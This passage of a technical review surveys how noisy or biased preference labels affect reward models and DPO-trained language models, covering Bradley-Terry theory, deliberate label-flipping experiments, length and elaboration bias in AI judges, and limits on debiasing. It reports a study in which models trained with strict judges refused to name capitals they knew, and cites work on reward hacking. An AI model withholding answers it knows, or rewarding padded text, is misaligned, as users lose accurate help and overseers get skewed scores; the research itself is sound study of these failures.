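| True gap | Clean probability | Noisy probability | Noisy log-odds | Information left | Noisy labels per clean label |
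|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.639 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.728 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.789 | 1.32 | 0.04 | 26 |

Pairs with a large score gap lose the most information, because the size of a large gap shows mainly in how rarely the worse text is preferred. At a gap of 4, about 93% of the labels favoring the worse text are flips, so they far outnumber the genuine preferences for it. It is still easy to tell which text is better, but hard to tell a gap of 4 from a gap of 5.

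These figures assume that the fit corrects for a known flip rate, using one of the methods in the later section on filtering and correction. An ordinary fit also shrinks the scores, and extra labels do not remove this shrinkage. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) uses Fisher information to show how the error of classical Bradley-Terry scores depends on the winning probabilities and on which items are compared.

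It is also impossible to clean the data by finding every flipped label. Suppose someone knew the true scores and had to decide whether a single label was flipped, with both answers equally likely beforehand. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu show that even the best rule would be wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|Δ|), which is 12% when the score gap |Δ| is 2 and 38% when it is 0.5. Finding every flip among n labels requires score gaps of roughly ln(n). For 250,000 labels that is about 12.4, far larger than the gaps in the examples above.

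### How a model memorises wrong labels

So far, the fitted scores have depended on the probabilities behind the labels. But a judge often labels each pair only once, and a flexible model can reduce its loss by fitting those individual labels. If a flipped label gave a poor essay on volcanoes a win over a good one, the model might learn to reward an unusual name that appears only in the poor essay. This would lower the training loss but wouldn't help the model score new texts.

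The model is prone to fitting incidental details in wrongly labelled pairs because a wrong label changes the score gap most when the model already scores the better text higher. If training repeats the same data, each wrong label produces another large update based on the same details.

Training for a single pass over the data limits the damage from wrong labels. The model's prediction for each pair comes only from other pairs, and the pair's label is then used for one small update to the shared weights. This protection is weaker if the same texts recur in many pairs, and it does not prevent shrinkage or the effects of errors that many labels share.

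In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, models trained for one pass on up to 300,000 noisy labels still improved as the number of labels grew, even though 33.6% of those labels differed from the gold scorer's ranking. The smallest model followed the predicted curve a little less closely than it did with clean labels (R² of 0.951 against 0.992). The paper's theorem covers Bradley-Terry noise but not labels flipped at a constant rate. Under Bradley-Terry noise, the best achievable gain grows with the number of labels at the same rate as with clean labels, but the guaranteed size of the gain depends on the noise. Because all the models were trained for a single pass, the experiment doesn't show how much that contributed to their robustness.

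One pass can also be too few. In another experiment, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate scoring model. They measured how often a reward model scored its answers above those of a model trained for two passes on clean labels. A second pass raised this win rate by about 12 percentage points when 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels were flipped, and by 8 points at 30%. The smaller gain at 30% is consistent with memorisation. The right number of passes evidently depends on how much the model has left to learn.

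For training that needs several passes over the data, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes moving the labels towards the model's own predictions after each pass, so that the scores of rarely seen texts change little.

Memorisation also hides label errors in the training data, because a model that has memorised a wrong label gives scores that match it. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* reports that estimates of the flip rate are too low when they use the model's training comparisons, so it estimates the rate on held-out comparisons.

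### Is the right order enough?

Shrunken gaps between scores may not matter if a scoring model only has to rank texts. Best-of-N picks the same answer whether the scores are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 100. Such a model needs what *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) calls order consistency, which means that the fitted scores put any two texts in the same order as the true scores do.

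They assume that a label is more likely to be right when the true gap is larger, with the probability rising from one half towards 1. They then prove that a model that almost always agrees with such labels must also put most pairs in the true order.

"Almost always" is a very demanding condition. Even with the most favourable constants in the bound, a model must agree with 98.4% of the labels before half of all pairs are guaranteed to be in the right order. If random errors affect 5% of labels, no model can be expected to agree with more than 95% of new ones, so the proposition guarantees nothing at realistic noise levels. It still gives a good reason to aim for order.

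In the experiments, gold scorers labelled 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers at six noise levels, with between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a fuller version of the paper, explains that the team concentrated the errors on close pairs because psychological research suggests that people confuse similar options. The team compared Bradley-Terry scoring models with classifiers trained to predict, from each answer alone, whether it had won its comparison. They judged each model by the gold score of the answer it rated highest out of 500.

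The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers lost less quality as the error rate rose. The simulated noise was temperature noise, which keeps the Bradley-Terry form, so this difference more likely comes from how well each method handles limited, noisy data than from the Bradley-Terry assumption. These results are weak evidence about constant flips, which would have put many more errors on pairs whose scores are far apart.

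Sun and colleagues also trained scoring models on very similar answers, the two middle-ranked of ten for each prompt. These models often failed to improve on the base model. This result is consistent with the table above, where ties keep the most information, because the table is about the size of one gap, while a scoring model has to learn which features of a text deserve a high score. Two nearly equal answers may differ in few features that matter, and in this simulation their labels were also the least reliable.

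### What clear preferences are worth

A scoring model can make larger errors and still choose well if the best answer is usually much better than the others. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise in terms of regret, the average loss in true score from choosing the answer the model ranks highest instead of the best one.

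Their margin condition limits the share of prompts on which the best answer is nearly tied with a rival. The share on which its chance of beating a rival is within t of one half must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)), with α between 0 and 1. Halving t halves this limit at α = 0.5 and cuts it to an eighth at α = 0.75, so near-ties are much rarer at the larger α.

Let E be the mean squared error of the scores. Regret is at most a constant times E^(1/3) without the condition, and the condition changes the exponent to 1/(3 − 2α). If more data reduces E to an eighth of its value, the bound on regret falls by a factor of 2 without the condition, 2.8 with it at α = 0.5, and nearly 8 as α approaches 1. The result holds for any way of fitting the scores, but it helps little with best-of-N, where near-ties are common.

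This theory does not cover labels flipped at a constant rate, because it assumes that the chance of a wrong verdict approaches zero as the gap grows. It also assumes bounded scores that change smoothly with the input. For neural networks, the main error term shrinks as N^(−β/(d + 2β)), where N is the number of labels, d is the number of input dimensions and β measures smoothness, so learning slows as d increases. With β = 2 and 1,000 dimensions, halving that term would take 2^502 times as many labels. Real scoring models learn far faster, presumably because texts vary in far fewer ways that matter, so the formula cannot be used to estimate how many labels are needed in practice.

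### How close to half the labels can be wrong?

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study DPO and related methods when labels are flipped at a constant rate. They assume that a language model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, one for each correct answer, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error on new examples stays near zero until the flip rate nears one half, then rises roughly linearly to 50%.

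With more labels, only flip rates closer to one half cause problems. The number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1 / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the flip rate and γ measures how tight the clusters are. The factor (1 − 2ε)² also appears in the information calculation at a tie. Going from 20% to 40% flips multiplies this bound by nine, and halving γ multiplies it by four. A similar result holds for labels with temperature noise, once that noise is converted into an equivalent flip rate.

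They checked the prediction by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements that did or did not express a given attitude. The average representations of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart for one attitude and 5.1 for another. As the theory predicts, accuracy held until a higher fraction of labels was flipped for the first attitude than for the second.

Sorting statements into two groups is easier than scoring essays because each statement has one of two fixed answers. Essays range continuously from poor to excellent, so a model that can sort statements despite 30% flipped labels may still rank two good essays in the wrong order.

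## Experiments that corrupt training labels on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real set of preference labels are wrong. Researchers therefore reverse a chosen share of the labels on purpose, train scoring models on the corrupted set, and test them on labels they haven't changed. They compare the results with those of a model trained on the original labels.

### Accuracy holds up while confidence falls

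In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) ran this kind of test on four public preference datasets and four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They flipped each training label with a fixed probability and measured how often the resulting reward models picked the labelled winner on held-out pairs. They concluded that performance was unaffected until they flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. At 30%, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their best accuracy.

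The percentage of best accuracy kept understates the loss, because random guessing is still right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, random guessing would keep 71% of it. The worst result was 78.9%, for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. Starting from 70%, accuracy would fall to about 55%, and the model would lose roughly three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The same model also lost the most on two of the other three datasets, so these results don't suggest that larger models tolerate more label errors.

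In every case, the models became less confident as the flip rate rose. Their predicted probabilities moved towards one half on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The theory of random flips predicts this shrinkage of score gaps. The lower confidence improved one measure of quality, the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, another of the datasets, this difference fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped, because the original model was overconfident and the flips made it less so. But Shen and colleagues point out that a model that gives every pair a probability of one half would get a perfect result on this measure.

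Accuracy can stay high despite many flipped labels when a dataset has more labels than the model needs. When two responses are nearly tied, a flip rate of 30% leaves 16% of the information in the labels. Depending on the model, 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy from the full dataset. The flips did more harm than this comparison suggests, since the models kept only 79% to 93% of their accuracy on HH-RLHF. Still, the comparison shows why "30% to 40%" can't be a fixed property of reward models, since accuracy should start to decline at a lower flip rate when there are fewer labels.

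### Smaller margins and different winners

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) mainly studies choice blindness, in which people don't notice that someone has replaced the option they chose. Wu asked 50 online workers to choose between chatbot answers and sometimes showed them the rejected answer as though they had picked it. The workers didn't object in 91% of 200 such trials. Ordinary annotation software doesn't swap people's choices, so this is not an error rate for labels, but the result led Wu to test how swapped labels would affect a reward model.

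Wu swapped the winner and loser in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs, chosen at random, and trained reward models on the pairs in a single pass. Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) five times at each level of corruption and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters) three times, and tested every model on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% swapped, which makes the labels pure noise, it fell by 17.4 points, to about the level of chance. The model's original accuracy was therefore only about 17 points above chance, and swapping 30% of the labels removed about a quarter of that margin.

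The reward margin, Wu's term for the average score gap between the answer people preferred and the other one, shrank much faster. According to a fitted curve, it halves at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Wu suggests that Gemma is more robust because of its larger capacity, but the two models also differed in architecture and learning rate. With enough labels, randomly flipping a fraction ε of them should shrink the margin to at most 1 − 2ε of its original size, whatever the model's capacity. The margin should therefore halve at 25% corruption or sooner, as DeBERTa's did. Gemma's slower decline probably comes from some detail of its training.

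Swapping labels changed the order of some texts as well as reducing the margin between them. A smaller margin does no harm if the order stays the same. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model picked a different winner from the clean model on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs. The share of changed winners rose to 20.4% at 30% corruption and 43.7% at 50%.

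Longer answers also gained an advantage. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.29 with 30% corruption. At 50% corruption it dropped to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores, was 0.39. Wu's summary describes a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, which mixes the two measures. The model trained on random labels therefore still ranked answers partly by length. Its labels contained no information about length, so the tendency must have come from elsewhere, such as the underlying language model.

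### Choosing answers with a corrupted model

Wu also tested the reward models in best-of-N selection. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small language model, generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked its highest-scoring answer from sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and a gold scorer rated the picks. With clean labels, selection raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption selection was effectively no better than picking an answer at random.

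The score each corrupted model gave its chosen answer kept rising as the number of candidate answers (N) increased, even at 50% corruption. This isn't evidence that the answers were getting better, because with any scoring model, the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32.

The gold scorer was the reward model Wu had trained on the uncorrupted labels. The experiment therefore measures how far corruption moves a model's choices away from the clean model's, even where the clean model was wrong. The clean model agreed with people on only about two-thirds of the test pairs, and its scores already correlated somewhat with length. The gain of 0.335 is also inflated, because a clean model both chose the answers and rated them. It is still unknown how much worse people would find the answers chosen by the corrupted models.

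### Detecting corruption that accuracy misses

A fall of 0.9 points in accuracy is easy to overlook, since sampling error is about 0.5 points on 8,552 pairs. McNemar's test is more sensitive because it compares two models on the same pairs and counts only those that exactly one model gets right. With the figures above, the clean model would be the only one right on about 522 pairs and the corrupted model on about 445. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

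In Wu's comparisons between single models, McNemar's test detected 10% corruption 64% of the time and corruption of 20% or more every time. Another test, which compared five clean models with five corrupted ones, detected every level of corruption. But both tests require a model trained on labels known to be clean, which a developer with one doubtful dataset doesn't have.

### Reversing close pairs and clear pairs

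Wu also swapped 30% of the pairs, chosen by margin. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, but swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa's winner differed from the clean model's on 23% of test pairs after the largest-margin pairs were swapped and on 40% after the smallest-margin pairs were.

Wu's result doesn't necessarily contradict Brocai and Becker's argument that errors on close pairs matter least for recovering a ranking, because Wu reversed the label on every close pair. A judge that can't tell which of two texts is better guesses, and is right about half the time. Guessing on the closest 30% of pairs makes about 15% of all labels wrong, and the right and wrong labels on those pairs cancel out. Reversing those pairs makes 30% of all labels wrong, all favouring the worse text.

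Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, gives a formula for the difference between guessed and reversed labels. A label counts as +1 if it names the better option and −1 if it names the worse one. If the probability of an error is q, the average label is 1 − 2q, which is 0 for a guess (q = 1/2) and −1 for a certain reversal (q = 1). Yu proves that errors concentrated near ties preserve the order of the options in expectation, as long as q stays below one half for every pair. Reversing close pairs breaks this condition because q is 1 for those pairs.

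Yu also tested the idea by training a program to land a simulated spacecraft, using only comparisons between its attempts. About 25% of the labels were wrong in each noisy condition. Errors spread evenly over all pairs cut the average final score from 262 to 70, although the runs varied widely. Errors concentrated near ties reduced the average only to 258. A version with an extra model that corrected for differences in the situations being compared did well under both kinds of noise. The task involved no language and no reward model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to text.

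The distinction between guessing and reversing explains why Wu's close pairs did harm, but not why the clear pairs did less, since Wu reversed all the labels in both groups. Simple theory predicts the opposite. Suppose a model scores texts on a single feature, their true quality, and the quality gaps between paired texts follow a normal distribution. Before corruption, every label names the better text. At the start of training, each label pushes on the feature's weight in proportion to the gap, so the closest 30% of pairs supply about 7% of the total push and the clearest 30% about 58%. Reversing the closest pairs leaves 86% of the original push. Reversing the clearest pairs leaves −17%, so the model learns to prefer worse texts.

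Real texts differ in many features, but it is hard to see how that would reverse the result. Wu doesn't specify how the margins were calculated. If they were the clean model's score for the human-preferred answer minus its score for the other, most of the smallest margins would be negative, meaning that the model disagreed with the human label. But flipping such labels can help. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that its reward model disagreed with, and a language model trained on the flipped labels improved more than one trained on the originals. Until someone repeats Wu's targeted test and explains the result, it is weak evidence about which pairs matter most.

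### Randomised labels are not flipped labels

Some experiments replace labels with random ones instead of reversing them. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated how much better one answer was than another on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a method that learns how large a score gap each level represents. They then replaced between 25% and 100% of the labels with levels drawn at random from all seven.

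If answer A is better according to the original label, three of the seven levels still favor A, three favor B and one is a tie, so only three in seven of the replaced labels have the wrong winner. The table shows this share for pairs that originally had a winner, along with the accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a similar benchmark.

| Labels replaced | Labels naming the wrong winner | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
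|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

If a tie counts as half an error, replacing 25% of the labels is like flipping 12.5% of them, and replacing all of them is like flipping 50%, which is pure noise. The result of 0.757 with half the labels replaced is therefore comparable to other studies' results at a flip rate of about 25%. Treating it as a result for 50% flips would make the reward model look far more robust than it is.

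Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels one level up or down, with equal probability. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when they moved every label. They call this systematic noise and present the result as evidence of robustness. In the sense used here, though, it is random error, because the upward and downward moves largely cancel. It is also mild, because moving a label by one level can create or break a tie but cannot reverse a preference.

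The highest of these scores, 0.846, came from the model with every label moved, and the lowest, 0.808, from the one with 75% moved. Differences of this size are probably chance variation between training runs. The drop from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% of the labels randomised is barely larger, and scores on RM-Bench did not fall at that level. The decline with 50% randomised is more convincing because it appears on both benchmarks.

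### From wrong labels to a worse language model

If developers use the labels to train a language model, a reward model's accuracy is only an intermediate result. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how noise affects the final language model. They trained with DPO, which needs no separate reward model, on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue.

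For each task, the team at Google used an 11-billion-parameter gold scorer. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They added errors to the gold scorer's verdicts in one of three ways:

- They flipped every label with the same probability.
- They used temperature noise, which causes most errors on close pairs.
- They added random amounts to the gold scores before comparing them, which also affects close pairs most.

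The researchers then trained the language model on the labels and measured its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold scorer scored its answer higher than the original model's.

When the flip rate was below 30%, each 10-point increase lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, where the win rate was above 50%, but it did harm at a flip rate of 50%.

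The decline steepens because the number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label grows faster and faster as the flip rate rises. When two responses are nearly tied, matching one clean label takes 25 noisy labels at a flip rate of 40% and 100 at 45%. A larger dataset should therefore move the steep part closer to a flip rate of one half. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias similarly suggest in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that noisy labels follow their predicted curve less closely because the noise takes more samples to average out.

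The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same flip rate, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate mattered more than the kind. Yu, by contrast, found that errors near ties did much less harm. One possible reason for the difference is that all eight answers in Gao's study came from the same language model, so many pairs were probably near ties already. Temperature noise strong enough to make 40% of the labels wrong also makes most verdicts nearly random, which leaves little difference between it and constant flips.

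These results apply to ordinary DPO, and newer methods can be less sensitive to flipped labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu compared their variant of DPO, trained with some labels flipped, with ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. Their variant won 53.4% of comparisons when 10% of labels were flipped, 53.7% at 20% and 55.1% at 30%. Since it beat ordinary DPO trained on clean labels at all three flip rates, part of its advantage presumably comes from something other than how it handles flipped labels.

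### How far artificial errors resemble a judge's

Deliberate corruption is useful for comparing training methods, because the experimenter can give each method the same errors. It can also reveal weaknesses in a measure of quality. In one case, accuracy hardly changed even though more than a tenth of the winners changed. It is harder to use these experiments to predict how much harm a particular judge's errors will do, because those errors have a different pattern from the ones added on purpose.

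Most experiments flip labels uniformly at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard way to represent noisy, subjective or contradictory human annotations. But Brocai and Becker's results suggest that uniform flips put too many errors on clear pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) adds more noise to close cases and calls this more realistic. The labels in that experiment record which of two preferences is stronger, so it tests a different kind of comparison.

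Other experiments tie the errors to a feature of the texts. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) selectively flips pairs by length to create a bias towards shorter answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also makes the probability of a flip depend on length, with flip rates of up to 40%, and tests the models on clean labels. These designs come closer to systematic error, but the experimenters choose the bias. The results can show whether a method handles a bias towards short answers, but not whether a given judge has that bias or one that nobody has thought of.

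The original labels usually contain errors before any are corrupted on purpose. Wu cites about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the HH-RLHF annotators, and estimates from this that 10% to 15% of the original labels were wrong. If both groups make independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25%. Wu also adds the corruption rate to the original error rate, but flipping a wrong label corrects it. If 25% of labels are wrong and 10% of all labels are flipped at random, the error rate rises to 30%, rather than the 35% that simple addition would give.

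These curves can be used to estimate the damage from a judge's rate of disagreement with people only if the judge's errors are random. Lee and colleagues' best judge disagreed with people on 22% of summary pairs, and at that flip rate Shen and colleagues' results would suggest almost no loss of accuracy. That estimate would not be valid if the judge simply preferred longer summaries, because its errors would not be random.

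These experiments also usually test models on labels that the researchers did not corrupt, whereas the developer of a quality filter often has only more labels from the same judge. Random errors in the judge's labels lower a model's agreement with them, because no model can predict random errors. QuRating's scoring model agreed with its judge on at least 93.5% of held-out pairs, so at most about 6.5% of those labels can have been random errors, far below the 30% that many of these experiments inject. This calculation puts no limit on systematic errors, because a scoring model can reproduce them.

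## Systematic judge errors that the scoring model learns

Labels with a systematic error push the scores in the same direction every time. The simplest case is a judge that gives longer texts a bonus. Let s be a text's true score, L its length in hundreds of words, and b the bonus for each hundred words. When the judge compares A with B, the gap behind its verdict is

s(A) − s(B) + b(L(A) − L(B)).

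Grouping the terms by text gives

[s(A) + bL(A)] − [s(B) + bL(B)].

The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but with scores of s + bL instead of the correct scores, s. As labels accumulate, the fitted scores converge to s + bL, apart from a constant that is the same for every text. More labels reduce the random scatter around these values but don't change b.

Suppose a judge's bias adds b = 0.5 points to a text's score for every 100 words. A clear explanation of fractions has a true score of 2 and takes 100 words, while a vague one has a true score of 1 and takes 400. The scores learned from this judge's labels approach 2.5 for the clear text and 3 for the vague one, so the scoring model ranks the vague text higher. An unbiased judge would prefer the clear text 73% of the time, but this judge prefers the vague one 62% of the time. Taking a majority vote over repeated comparisons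 makes this error more likely. If the labels are independent, the vague text wins 68% of majority votes with three labels and about 99% with 101.

A judge that adds a bonus of b per unit of length reverses a pair whenever the longer text is worse by less than b times the difference in length, so the bonus does the most harm between texts of similar quality. It is also harder to notice than random flips, because the biased score gaps still add up exactly. The gap from text A to text C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Random flips at a constant rate break this equality.

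A scoring model that can't detect a feature can't learn to reward it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses this as a defence by having reward models score answers through a written rubric, which leaves them less capacity to learn a bias that depends on information missing from the rubric. The defence helps little against length bias, because length is easy to infer from many other features of a text.

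### When only some labels are biased

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider human raters whose preferences shift under stressful working conditions, perhaps towards answers that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of the labels comes from such conditions, and the probability of favouring one answer rises by δ for those labels, the overall probability rises by f × δ. For example, if the probability rises by 15 percentage points for 20% of the labels, an evenly matched pair moves from 50% to 53%, and the fitted score gap from 0 to 0.12.

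A score gap of 0.12 is small, but it recurs on every prompt of the same kind, and training a language model on the scores can enlarge its effect. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength λ, that keeps the trained model close to the original. If training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty, an extra gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 if λ is 0.1.

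Raters who share working conditions may also make the same errors at the same time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't change the expected shift, which is f × δ.

This argument uses illustrative numbers, not measurements, and most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation rather than preference labelling. But the arithmetic holds whatever the cause. For example, if a provider updated a judge halfway through a labelling job and the new version favoured longer texts, half of the labels would contain the bias.

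### Why comparisons alone cannot reveal the bias

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons contain no information about b when each text has its own quality score. In that case, it is impossible to estimate b from the labels and subtract the bonus.

In the fractions example, the labels determine only that the vague text leads by 0.5 points overall. If there is no length bonus, the vague text is better by 0.5 points. If the bonus is 0.5 points per hundred words, the clear text is better by 1 point, and if the bonus is 1 point per hundred words, the clear text is better by 2.5 points. In all three cases, the predicted share of labels favoring the vague text is 62%. In general, adding δ × L to every quality score and subtracting δ from b leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

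A judge's preference for a position doesn't have this problem, because swapping the order of the texts separates it from quality.

The proof doesn't directly cover scoring models, which have no separate score for each text. But if a scoring model can compute length, the effect of length can still be shifted between the model's own score and an explicit correction for length. Deciding how much belongs in each then requires an assumption about how quality relates to length.

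Xu and colleagues checked the result on 48 sets of real verdicts from four judges. They fixed the bias at different values, refitted the quality scores each time, and measured how well each version fit the verdicts. The fit was identical to four decimal places, even in the largest sets, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. They note that the underlying mathematics is old and would not surprise a specialist in psychological testing, but they object that researchers still report "debiased" scores as though the data had determined the correction.

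### Two ways to get the missing information

The first is to show the judge a short and a wordy version of the same content, and to require both versions to have the same quality score. Any preference between the two then measures the bias. With this design, the verdicts did contain evidence about b, which grew about sixteenfold as the number of paired contents rose from 8 to 40. Someone must still decide that the extra words add no value. The design also requires control over how the texts are written, which a team filtering existing web pages doesn't have unless it rewrites a sample of them.

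The second approach is to make an assumption and test it on a few trusted labels. The usual correction assumes that quality and length are unrelated, so it treats every association between length and winning as bias. In simulations, this helped when the true correlation between quality and length was low and did harm when it was high. The point at which it began to do harm ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the settings. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries scored by people, longer summaries did get better human scores. With the correction, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52% without it.

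Xu and colleagues therefore propose a gate that applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected ones. With ten or more trusted labels, the gate never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. Those trials reused 60 sets of texts, so the true failure rate for a new set could be as high as 6%. But with 40 trusted labels, the gate applied the correction in only 59% of trials in which the length preference was spurious.

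### Fifteen judges compared

To find out which judges have the bias, the team built answers to factual questions from true and false statements. They defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They also added authoritative-sounding but uninformative clauses to some answers. They assigned these clauses independently of quality, so the assumption behind the correction was true in this test.

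Each set had 30 answers, five of them completely correct. The table covers nine of the 15 judges. It gives the estimated bonus for elaboration and the share of the five best answers that the fitted scores placed in the top five.

| Judge | Estimated bonus | Best five found, uncorrected | Best five found, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 1.45 | 64% | 86% |
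| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.32 | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1.00 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

Cheap judges had a strong bias. In frontier judges, any bias was too small to change the top five, though Xu and colleagues describe it as absent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had a positive bias estimate, and the best answers were at least a full point better than the rest, so a small bias might reverse closer pairs. The team also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on only one set of answers. Correcting Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred shorter answers, made its ranking worse.

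A judge can be biased towards text that looks substantial without preferring long text in general, so word count may be the wrong feature to check. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer in every pair of equal quality, but it penalised answers with obvious filler. This could help explain why Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in their 21 judges.

### Errors that carry over to new questions

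A scoring model has to score texts that no judge compared, so the judge errors that matter most are those that generalise. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which errors generalise when a judge rewards a language model directly. Their experiments used no preference pairs or separate scoring model, so the results apply to scoring models only by analogy.

Researchers trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer that the grader accepted earned 1 point, a rejected answer earned nothing, and "I don't know" earned half a point. Each run trained a model on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. Across 814 runs, the graders included an answer key, five judges of similar size to the trained models, a much stronger judge, and artificial graders with errors the researchers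 added by hand.

At their normal settings, the small judges accepted so many wrong answers that the trained models hardly learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the minimum probability of correctness for accepting an answer. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers and rejected many that it rated very likely to be right.

After training with one such judge, Llama refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that it could name before. None of these questions had appeared in training. The training set contained only 12 correct answers about former states, and the judge had rejected 11 of them. Llama still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it also got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had not erased that knowledge.

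To test the cause, they copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of former-state capitals when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. With a more lenient judge, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key, changing the 12 verdicts raised refusals from 5% to 90%. The trained model was also more extreme than its judge. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

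Errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. Training with a grader that had the correct answers didn't carry over much either, correcting only about one extra answer per hundred new questions.

The researchers put the different errors on one scale by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions.

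| Grader's behaviour | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Rewards wrong answers picked at random | 0.01 |
| Rewards wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects right answers because it is strict | 0.17–0.27 |
| Rewards wrong answers that every judge accepts | 0.26 |
| Rewards long answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects right answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

Models learn a judge's errors when those errors follow something visible in the question or answer. A scoring model would probably do the same, because it uses the same weights for every text. If a judge marked down a dozen good texts on one subject, a quality filter trained on its labels might mark down every text on that subject. Yue and Vance did not test this, and their results come from short answers and small models. The largest losses also depended on strict thresholds, which pairwise labels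 don't have.

The missing capitals did not show up in overall accuracy or abstention rates. Models trained with the judges withheld about as many answers they knew as models whose graders had rejected correct answers at random, but they did so on different kinds of question. A scoring model's overall agreement with its judge could hide a similar problem if the affected texts were a small part of the test set.

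### What a jury changes

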